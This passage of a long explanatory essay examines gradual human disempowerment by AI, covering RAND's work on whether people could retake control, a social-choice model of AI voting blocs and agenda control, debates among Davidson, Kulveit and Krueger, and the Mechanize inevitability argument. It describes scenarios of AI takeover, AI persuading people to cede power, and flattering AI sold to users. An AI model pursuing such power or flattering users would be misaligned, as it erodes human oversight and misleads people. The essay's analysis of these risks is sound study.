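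Economists' standard objection to the forecast that AI will remove the need for people is that, even if machines were better at everything, people could still do whatever they were least bad at, for some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks that employing people would become more trouble than it was worth, much as few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it. The wage might also be too low to buy food.

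Competition would then put organisations that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. The 80,000 Hours profile describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Duvenaud expects people to consider it irresponsible for a hospital to let a human surgeon operate. In both examples the machine is better, so handing over the decision is not a mistake.

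The losses could spread from the economy to politics. Duvenaud suggests that people without jobs might depend on government payments and spend their time campaigning for larger ones. Governments would find this destabilising, which would give them a reason to limit citizens' influence. If AI also produced most of what people read and watched, and some of it persuaded them that handing over more decisions was right, companies and governments would meet less resistance to automating further decisions.

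### What could make the loss permanent

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control from AI. The AIs in control would have to agree to return it. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And removing AI from all the organisations that depend on it might be too complex and expensive. Lost skills and high costs could prevent people from taking back control even if their AIs obeyed every order. For example, people might no longer know how to run a hospital without AI.

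MIT describes an economic model in which shared knowledge has a tipping point. People who learn for themselves also add to this shared knowledge, which lasts only if they keep renewing it. Very accurate AI gives them less reason to learn.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a loss could become irreversible. Suppose a profession has 100 units of knowledge and forgets a fifth of it every year. Learning adds 20 units a year as long as the stock is at least 50. Below 50, too few experts remain to teach, and learning adds only 5. Without AI, the stock stays at 100. Now suppose AI cuts learning to 5 units a year. After four years the stock is about 56, and it recovers if the profession gives up AI. After five years it is just under 50, and giving up AI no longer helps, because learning stays at 5 units a year and the stock keeps falling towards 25.

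Nothing dramatic happens in the fifth year, so a slow decline may come without a clear warning. But the example assumes that only human experts can teach. Beginners could also learn from books, recordings or the AI itself, which might lower the threshold or remove it.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track how much decision-making power people still have. A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members can settle it together whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. The three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and composition of the minimal ones.

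Suppose a bank has a lending committee with five seats and majority rule. Any three members can settle a vote, so five humans form

$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

minimal coalitions. The bank then gives two of the seats to AIs that always vote together. The AIs can win with any one of the three humans, which makes three minimal coalitions. The three humans can also win without the AIs, which makes a fourth. If the bank gives a third seat to an AI that votes with the other two, the AIs no longer need anyone else.

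| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Those that include AIs | Those with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Three humans and two AIs that vote together | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two humans and three AIs that vote together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two AIs on the committee, humans still have most of the seats, but the AIs' votes decide the outcome whenever the humans disagree. If each human were equally likely to vote either way, the humans would disagree three-quarters of the time.

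This influence comes from voting as a bloc. Two AIs that voted independently would have no more power than any other two members, and there would still be ten minimal coalitions. Copies of the same model might well vote as a bloc, since they would tend to make the same mistakes, but AIs that represented owners with different interests might not.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce people's power. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision. If the bank automated part of the committee's work and cut the committee from five humans to three, only three minimal coalitions would remain, each with two members. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AIs gain decision-making power, as when the bank gives them seats. The third is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach people. Boudreaux considers this the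 most subtle because people may never learn what the AI left out.

A classic example from voting theory shows how powerful control of an agenda can be, even when every option reaches the voters. Five humans must choose among lending policies A, B and C. They vote between two policies, then between the winner and the third. Two members rank the policies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A therefore beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two.

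| First vote | Winner of the first vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C |
| B against C | B | A |
| C against A | C | B |

Software that only schedules the votes can therefore determine the winner, provided it has accurate information about the members' preferences and they vote for what they prefer. Someone who looked only at the seats would not notice this, because humans still hold all five and any three of them can still win a vote.

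In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee with three AIs has reached that point, but so has a dictatorship or a committee on which three humans always vote together. Power is completely concentrated in all three cases, and whether people or machines hold it depends on who is in the coalition.

Applying the model to an organisation requires knowing who has authority in practice. Cigna's doctors had the formal power to refuse claims, so a count based on the rules would have put a human in every decisive coalition, even if the doctors never opened a file. The model describes what to measure as a society moves towards the end state, but it doesn't give the probability of getting there.

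### Would the people who own AI lose control too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He thinks the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI, which pursues goals that people didn't intend, or end with power concentrated among a few people.

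Davidson argues that if people stop earning wages and AIs don't earn any, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Their AIs can invest the money for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the rest.

This could protect people's incomes without protecting their political influence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income. Workers share 60 of them equally as wages, and 40 go to owners of capital. If the richest tenth of people own 90% of the capital, everyone else receives 54 units in wages and 4 from capital, which is 58% of all income. AI then replaces every worker and raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to owners of capital. Everyone else now receives 100 units, up from 58, but their share of income has dropped to 10%. People still own everything,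 as Davidson expects, but if political influence depends on relative wealth, most people have lost much of their influence.

Davidson then asks how the people at the top could lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Aligned AI could give them truthful advice and warn them of a coming disaster. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to keep agreements. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson made this guess after only a couple of days of work on the question and calls the whole post "very rough".

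Kulveit replied in the discussion under Davidson's post that much depends on what "aligned" means. An AI could do what its developer wants, and handle conflicts between those wants tolerably well, without protecting people's influence. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the individuals who nominally run it. Officials may then end up rubber-stamping its decisions, but if the AI serves the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship.

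Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. They might manage this collectively, through a legislature that sets the goals of a government's AI much as it now writes rules for civil servants. That would avoid both of Kulveit's outcomes. But legislators would need to understand the AI's actions well enough to notice when the rules had failed, and they might depend on the same AI for that understanding.

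David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that leaders could see the danger and accept it anyway. A leader might agree to let an AI take over in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even when cooperation would benefit all of them, they might fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson objected that this still sounded like misalignment, because leaders with aligned AI could hand power to a system that kept representing their interests. Krueger replied that the problem lies in the trade-offs people face, not in the AI's goals. Krueger also expects safer AI to perform much worse, in which case competition could stop people from using it even once they knew how to build it.

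In online comments, Duvenaud asks whether collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to, become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The dispute depends on this factual question. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a treaty that humans would have missed. They might also compete to make threats that they couldn't withdraw, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. Duvenaud doesn't claim to know which would happen, and concedes that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough.

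People may also not get such advisers. Duvenaud doubts that a government would let citizens use an AI that could organise effective opposition to it. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the thesis, suggests that companies might avoid selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations in which they risked handing over their judgment makes this a little more plausible. Davidson found the case more convincing than expected but still didn't think the risk was large, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, which might carry over to other subjects, and the companies' own employees would want truthful versions.

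Neither side expects most people to keep their influence automatically once nobody needs their work. It may matter little to the baker whether an AI or one of a few dozen owners has the final say over lending. But it matters more to her chances of ever regaining a say, because people could still persuade, outvote or overthrow human owners.

### Kings and aristocrats

Duvenaud compares the future owners of AI to English kings and aristocrats. The king once had absolute power but became a figurehead. The aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly failed to share in the wealth that industry created. Kulveit adds that Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend it. If formal authority and enormous wealth didn't protect the kings and aristocrats, they might not protect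 the owners of AI either.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, James II lost the throne in 1688 after defying Parliament, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the history resembles a violent AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in others, which is closer to the older fear of power-seeking AI than to gradual disempowerment.

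The same commenter saw a closer parallel in culture. Many of the best writers were commoners who argued for giving the people more power, and they convinced some of the aristocrats who read them. If AI produced the most engaging books and films, it could similarly persuade people to give power to AI. But Louis XVI's court had few writers as witty as Voltaire to defend it. If AI makes good writing cheap, people who want to defend human control could produce equally engaging work, even with far less money.

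The history also supports the claim that being needed gives people power. English kings needed taxes and soldiers, and Parliament could bargain because it controlled much of the money. The history gives weaker support to the claim that owners lose out. The aristocrats fell behind largely because their wealth was in land while the new wealth came from industry, and a landowner who bought shares in railways could keep up. The owners Davidson describes would have AIs to move their money for them. Duvenaud replied that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter pointed out that such limits restrict AIs at least as much, so they favour the few people allowed to invest over the AIs.

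Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's paper in January 2025, accepted that the aristocracy had declined but noted that few people think this was bad. The comparison doesn't show whether humanity's decline would be bad, because the aristocrats' descendants lived on in the new society with the same rights as everyone else.

### What would count as evidence

A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* complained that it needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The criticism is fair because almost any single event is compatible with a slow loss of influence. Still, some developments would make the thesis more or less credible.

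| Question | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do states still serve people whose work they don't need? | Rights and public services shrink as governments rely less on taxes from wages | Voters win a share of the income from AI and keep it |
| Can leaders redirect the AI their organisations depend on? | Boards and ministers try, then give up because the cost is too high | They change course at a cost they can bear |
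| Does good advice help rivals cooperate? | Leaders understand the danger but continue to race | Rivals use AI to reach agreements that had previously failed, and keep them |
| Can organisations return decisions to people? | Attempts fail because nobody has the skills | Attempts succeed even after years of automation |

There is little systematic measurement of the erosion of human decision-making, and Moon and Boudreaux report that no widely accepted metrics for it exist. They recommend tracking who belongs to decisive coalitions over time. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. In June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

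Override rates are easy to collect but, like the approval rate for Claude Code's commands, hard to interpret. A fall from 10% to 2% could mean that the machine makes fewer errors or that the reviewer now misses four in five errors. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, can show which has happened. But Anthropic's experiment covered one product, and He and colleagues' code review records covered one company. The thesis is about a trend across many institutions, which would take years of comparable data to detect.

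People disagree about whether a gradual loss would leave enough time to respond. Davidson argues that a gradual process lets people understand the problem as it develops and respond with the help of powerful AI, so they can leave much of the work until later. Duvenaud expects a gradual loss to come first and create the conditions for a fast one. For example, a coup would be easier to carry out if a government had automated much of its army and its citizens had lost touch with how the state worked.

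Past reversals are encouraging but don't test the thesis very well. Australian courts and tribunals found against Robodebt, and the US Supreme Court restored federal judges' discretion over sentencing. In both cases, people outside the system could still examine and overrule it. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about a society in which the courts, the press and the voters have come to rely on AI as well. A harder test would be whether a court that used AI to research and draft its judgments could still recognise that a government was using AI unlawfully and make it stop.

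## Is full displacement inevitable?

Kulveit and his co-authors warn of a loss of human influence because they think people could still prevent it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nobody can prevent the automation that would cause this loss. They claim that machines will eventually do virtually every human job, and that people can choose only whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

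All three founded Mechanize, whose business is automation, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) that Google was in talks with the company in August 2026 over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The founders stood to gain if people accepted their conclusion, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't make them wrong.

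### The case for a fixed path

Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon combines them. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model.

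Societies that have had no contact with each other also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, currency and tax officials, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and his co-authors infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Governments have tried to hold back useful technologies and failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted chips with a back door for the government, but that policy collapsed within five years.

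The last step compares full automation with tools that assist people. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and his co-authors expect the same in nearly every job, so they think firms and countries that keep human workers will fall behind. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and say people can dam the stream for a while but never stop it. They also make the separate claim that full automation is desirable.

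### Ellul, Heilbroner and Winner

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a fixed path and largely determines how society is arranged. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak version of it in *The Technological Society* (1954). His subject was "technique", which included any method chosen for its efficiency, such as a machine or a sentencing table. Once people judge methods by efficiency alone, Ellul argued, the comparison in effect settles the choice, and the person who seems to choose only records the result. A bank that adopts a credit score after comparing default rates fits this description quite well.

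The American economist Robert Heilbroner used much of the same evidence as Mechanize's founders. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he cited simultaneous inventions and the absence of great leaps ahead as signs that technology follows a sequence. But he thought determinism held mainly in a particular period, when capitalism had released the forces of technical change and societies had only weak means of guiding them. On that account, technology would have less power over a society that developed stronger means of guiding it.

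The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some technologies leave people wide freedom in how to design and use them, while others require or best fit a particular arrangement of authority. The atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command. Winner also thought that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit make it hard to change. A bank can easily add a field for a loan officer's notes when it orders its lending software, but would find this much harder after dismissing the officers.

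### Inventing a machine and using it

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. Suppose $n$ teams work independently on a machine, and each has a probability $p$ of building it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 20 teams each have an independent 20% chance of making a discovery, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.8%. If one team refuses on principle to try, the chance is still 98.6%. But if a rule that binds all the teams cuts each one's chance to 1%, the chance that any succeeds falls to 18%. Repeated discovery therefore shows little about what people could achieve by acting together.

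It shows even less about how people will use an invention. One success is enough to create a machine, but each organisation that might use it must then decide whether to let it replace human judgment.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, makes a similar point about the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. Rough ground might explain some of this, and Barnett and his co-authors do allow for local conditions. But tennis and baseball already use the same cameras in different ways, and if local conditions can determine whether people use an invention as basic as the wheel, the laws a bank operates under may well determine how it uses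 a credit score.

### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

Barnett and his co-authors raise two possible exceptions themselves. One is nuclear power, which they say has been restricted because substitutes are available, since a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. This is plausible, but it still leaves countries a lot of choice. France, the United States and Germany had the same scientific knowledge, yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, the United States gets less than a fifth, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

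People can also create substitutes. Drago points out that governments paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete with fossil fuels, and that this support helped make them competitive. So the lack of a good substitute today doesn't show that there will never be one.

The obvious substitute for a machine's decision is a person's. The Mechanize argument itself implies that people can limit the machine's use where a person is nearly as good and costs little more. A baseball umpire meets that condition, but a loan officer whose afternoon costs $200 does not, at least on price. As software improves, fewer decisions will meet it.

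Barnett and his co-authors prefer nuclear weapons as a test of the claim that people don't forgo a decisive advantage, because nothing else could replace these weapons. Nine states now have them, which supports the claim. But the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. No government has publicly given a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons by itself, even though missiles can arrive within half an hour. In 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm.

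Barnett and his co-authors accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. Even its feasibility is doubtful. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, after most of their attempts had failed, and nobody has shown that the method would be safe for a child. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that people can resist a tempting technology. Nuclear power is a real exception, but only to the claim that a technology's use is fixed.

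### When assistance can compete

The cleaning example points to a limit on human work. If a loan officer has to spend five minutes on each file, the officer can decide at most 12 files an hour, however well software prepares them.

How much this matters depends on what is at stake in each decision. The bank expected to gain $500 from lending to the baker. If five minutes of an officer's time costs $5, that is 1% of the gain, which a bank could easily afford, but a full assessment for $200 would take 40%. Spending five minutes on each of the hundreds of commands that a coding agent runs would make the agent pointless. Full automation has the greatest advantage when decisions are many and individually small, and much less when a court passes a sentence or a company chooses whether to close a factory. A person may still make those decisions worse, as most bail judges did, but that is a problem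 of accuracy rather than scale.

Drago hopes that early investment could make assistive AI competitive, as it did for solar power. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total production doubled. Suppose an assistive tool costs $100 a task, a fully automatic one costs $60, and both get cheaper at that rate. After three doublings, the assistive tool costs about $51, so it is the cheaper option if production of the automatic tool hasn't grown. If production of the automatic tool also doubles three times, that tool costs about $31 and remains cheaper. Early customers can influence which design survives, as Noble believed the Air Force did with machine tools.

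Drago admits that nobody can guarantee this result. People who lose their income to automation would have little money to buy tools that help them compete with it, so the opportunity may not last. Drago's company develops AI for individual users, so Drago has a commercial interest on the other side.

### What regulation could still settle

Barnett and colleagues argue only that people cannot forgo a transformative technology altogether, and they concede that "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This concession matters to the question of who decides, because a government could require a loan officer to make each decision, which would regulate the use of software without preventing any invention.

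Barnett and his co-authors return to the stronger conclusion by arguing that a country without AI would quickly fall behind the rest of the world. But a country can reserve some decisions for people without giving up AI. It could use AI to design drugs, for example, while human judges continued to pass sentence.

How far such a country would fall behind depends on whether its rule reduces output once or slows growth. Take two countries that start with equal output. If the rule costs one of them 2% of its output every year, that country stays 2% behind. If the rule instead cuts its growth from 30% to 20% a year, the other country's output after 20 years is larger by a factor of

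$$\left(\frac{1.30}{1.20}\right)^{20} \approx 5.$$

These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between the two cases. Having people approve loans or criminal sentences probably imposes something like a fixed cost, while having them approve every step of AI research might slow growth itself. A government that feared a rival would find slower growth much harder to accept, so the Mechanize argument is strongest for decisions like those in AI research.

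Delay can also change the outcome. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by a self-described technological determinist, gives the example of the British Empire. Britain was going to lose its colonies eventually, but the United States fought a war for independence, Canada and Australia gained it gradually, and India's came with partition, mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths. Those differences still affect the countries today. The reply also mentions the Amish, who have kept their way of life despite strong economic incentives to abandon it. Their example is encouraging for a small community, but they don't have to defend themselves against a foreign army.

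### How views of history shape the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about which events count as evidence. Drago calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up never offered a decisive advantage. That is a little too strong, since the position would be refuted if every country renounced a technology that everybody had expected to bring large and quick gains. But Barnett and his co-authors offer no way to measure a technology's advantage before seeing whether people adopt it.

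The list of failed bans also leaves out bans that worked for a long time. China kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for centuries, even though silk was extremely valuable. According to a Byzantine historian, monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in the sixth century. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much one values the centuries of delay.

Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), written before the Mechanize essay appeared, argues that disputes about AI's future often depend on such views of history and that technical knowledge alone cannot settle them. It mainly distinguishes people who expect advanced AI to transform society from those who doubt it. Some in the first group consider the transformation certain, while others think it only likely.

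One of their examples is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who expects it to level off. Modis uses an S-shaped curve such as

$$x(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}.$$

Well below its limit, $K$, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so early data can fit either pattern. Forecasts that growth will level off can also set the limit too low. Modis once expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now above 90%.

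Fisher and Severini also argue that a belief in inevitability can be partly self-fulfilling. If governments and companies think a rival is bound to build powerful AI, each has a reason to build it first. This is a convincing account of a race between AI laboratories, but it explains less about ordinary displacement, because a bank manager can drop a reviewer to save $2.50 a case without believing that automation is inevitable.

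### Four strengths of claim

"Inevitable" can cover four claims that differ greatly in strength.

| Claim | What it means for loan decisions | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Likely without intervention | Banks hand decisions to software if nobody stops them | Good where software is cheaper and about as accurate |
| Costly to prevent | A bank can keep its officers' judgment but earns less | Good in the same cases, though the cost varies widely |
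| Preventable only by joint action | A bank that holds back alone loses its customers, but a law that binds every bank would work | Good in competitive markets, weak for courts and sports leagues |
| Unpreventable | Officers lose their real authority even if every government tries to protect it | Not established |

The Mechanize argument supports the first two claims for many decisions, and the claim about joint action wherever competition is strong. Keeping human judgment in some decisions would require an agreement between rival states, which is much harder to achieve than a national banking law. But the conclusion that displacement is "unpreventable" depends on assuming that people will never coordinate much better than they do now.

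Jan Kulveit disputes that assumption in a reply to the essay. Kulveit agrees that humanity doesn't currently behave much like a single agent, but thinks it could become better at acting deliberately and then choose among technologies. In practice, Kulveit expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. Such coordination is only a possibility, and the mixed record of arms control is a reason for caution. But to show that displacement can't be prevented, Barnett and his co-authors would have to rule that possibility out, and they don't try to.

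A better argument for the strongest claim is that people inside organisations may stop exercising judgment even where the law requires their approval. The accounts of Cigna's doctors suggest that a loan officer could sign every loan, as a law required, without assessing each one. If nobody could design a job in which people keep checking a machine that is almost always right, even a perfectly enforced law would preserve only their formal authority. The evidence on attention makes this a serious worry, but it comes from particular arrangements, many of them badly designed, and doesn't show that every arrangement would fail.

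### How fast could it happen?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They reject the determinist view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, a view they observe is shared by some of the AI industry's harshest critics. They also ask how institutions could test drugs faster, and don't want to protect every existing procedure.

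Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in safety-critical fields AI spreads decades after its invention. Credit scoring fits that pattern, since lenders took more than 20 years after Meehl's review to adopt it widely, but the software company that doubled its output in ten months does not. New firms could also avoid much of the delay, because a bank that has never employed loan officers has nobody to retrain and no old procedure to replace.

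Even Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, doesn't expect full automation very soon. In November 2026, Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the subject with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median estimate as 2040, meaning Erdil thinks full automation is about as likely to come after that year as before it.

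Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months without any more computers. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, institutions may have very little time to adapt. Patel's summary doesn't make clear whether "full automation" means that machines could do every job or that they already do. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect a long gap between the two.

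## Should displacement be resisted?

If people can keep some decisions from machines, they still have to ask whether they should. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year about who qualifies for housing aid. Its staff get 8% of them wrong, and a machine would get 5% wrong. Leaving the decisions to the staff would then result in 3,000 more errors a year than using the machine.

That is a net figure. If the staff and the machine would both get the same 2,000 cases wrong, switching to the machine would prevent wrong decisions for 6,000 people but cause them for 3,000 others whose cases the staff would have decided correctly. Anyone who wants to keep the staff should be able to justify that choice to the 6,000.

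### The case against resisting

In *Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book* (1986), Paul Meehl wrote that it was not sound ethical practice to make an important forecast about a student, a criminal or a patient by the less efficient method while charging ten times as much. He called the fact that the old method felt warmer to the forecaster "a shabby excuse indeed". In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules* (2002), Dawes cited roughly 150 studies against professionals' belief that they must "exercise judgment" in decisions critical to other people's lives.

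Public pressure can produce the same harm. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the city gave in to its residents and went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Each dig at a house with sound pipes presumably made another household wait longer.

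Human discretion can also hide bias. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose work Danaher discusses in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that automated profiling protects minorities by limiting officials' discretion. Zarsky suspects that some of the majority's unease about profiling comes from losing a bias in its favour. Danaher doesn't fully agree, because designers can build their biases into software. But as with credit scores, a regulator can inspect a formula more easily than officials' private habits.

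Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the case for replacing flawed human decision-makers with machines ignores the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. They may be right, but anyone who defends human decisions has to say what those considerations are and why they justify 3,000 errors.

Automation could also do far more than reduce mistakes. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps the means to eliminate chronic pain. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying a treatment that would prevent one death in a hundred by one year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. That is a serious argument against slowing medical research, but it gives little reason to automate bail hearings, since no cure depends on who conducts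 them. Barnett and colleagues also assert that the benefits will probably far exceed the downsides, without estimating either.

### What a human decision has to be worth

Let $e_H$ and $e_M$ be the error rates of people and the machine, $L$ the harm that an error does, and $v$ the value of having a person make the decision, apart from its accuracy. Keeping people is justified when

$$v > (e_H - e_M)\,L.$$

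In the housing example, the error rates differ by 3 percentage points. A human decision therefore has to be worth more than $30 if an error does $1,000 of harm, and more than $3,000 if an error does $100,000 of harm.

When people make more mistakes than machines, a decision's seriousness is not enough reason to leave it to a person, because the extra mistakes also do more harm in serious decisions. Many people think that machines can handle trivial decisions but that grave ones must stay with people. To defend that view, they have to show that the value of having a human decide rises faster with the stakes than the harm does.

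The comparison treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If the average machine error did 1.6 times as much harm as the average human one, the total harm would be the same. This could happen if the staff made mistakes mostly in borderline cases while the machine sometimes refused a family with an overwhelming claim. That would still be an argument about outcomes, and an agency could settle it by examining the errors. The justifications that follow mostly claim that a human decision has some value beyond its outcome.

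### Choices that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgment and draws on non-mathematical factors such as emotion.

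Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial or psychiatric decisions, and that some of these would be correct. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he objected that computers would always reach their decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so a lower error rate doesn't answer his objection.

It isn't obvious why the basis for a decision should matter if the result is right. One possible reason is that some decisions also convey a message. A judge who sends a man to prison for five years tells him, on the community's behalf, that he did wrong. Perhaps only someone who knows what it is like to feel guilt or lose years of life can say that sincerely.

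But the man also has an interest in not serving two extra years by mistake. If judges erred in 8% of sentences and a machine in 5%, judges would give the wrong sentence to 30 more defendants in every thousand, and few of those defendants would think the judge's understanding of prison made up for it. Huq adds that human judgment can be humiliating. A powerful stranger examines a person's failings, often in public and in a hurry, and may dislike the person. Some people might find it easier to be judged by a machine that has no feelings about them.

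Weizenbaum is more persuasive about decisions that have no correct answer. He quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt's complaint that the American officials who ran the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". By calculating better, they might have learned how to win, but not whether the war was worth fighting. Even Huq, who rejects most arguments for human decisions, would keep machines away from "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". A machine could still estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, while a person decides how much risk justifies prison.

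### Someone to answer for the decision

*AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable." A person who is accountable has a reason to decide carefully, and has to explain the decision to anyone it harms and put it right.

Putting a human in charge only on paper can defeat both purposes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes people who are blamed when automated systems they had little control over fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

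One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and her job was to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police said she had been watching a television show on her phone, so she wasn't blameless. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring a car that seldom required her to act, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

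Nevada planned a similar role for the referees who rule on contested unemployment claims. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a system in which AI analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling for a referee to sign. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Signing puts the referee's name on a ruling that may turn out to be wrong, but it is easier than disagreeing. A referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

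Accountability therefore requires control over the outcome, which a signature doesn't provide. But the accountable person doesn't have to decide every case. A law could require an agency to compensate everyone its software wrongly refuses and hold a named official accountable for the error rate. The law would need to name someone because shared accountability often leads to none, as the consultant Guy Pearce tells Bonderud. The agency could then use the machine and avoid the 3,000 extra errors. Such a law works less well where money can't repair the harm, as with years in prison.

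### Power that people can question

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. His concern is legitimacy, which a public process needs in order to exercise authority over people rightfully.

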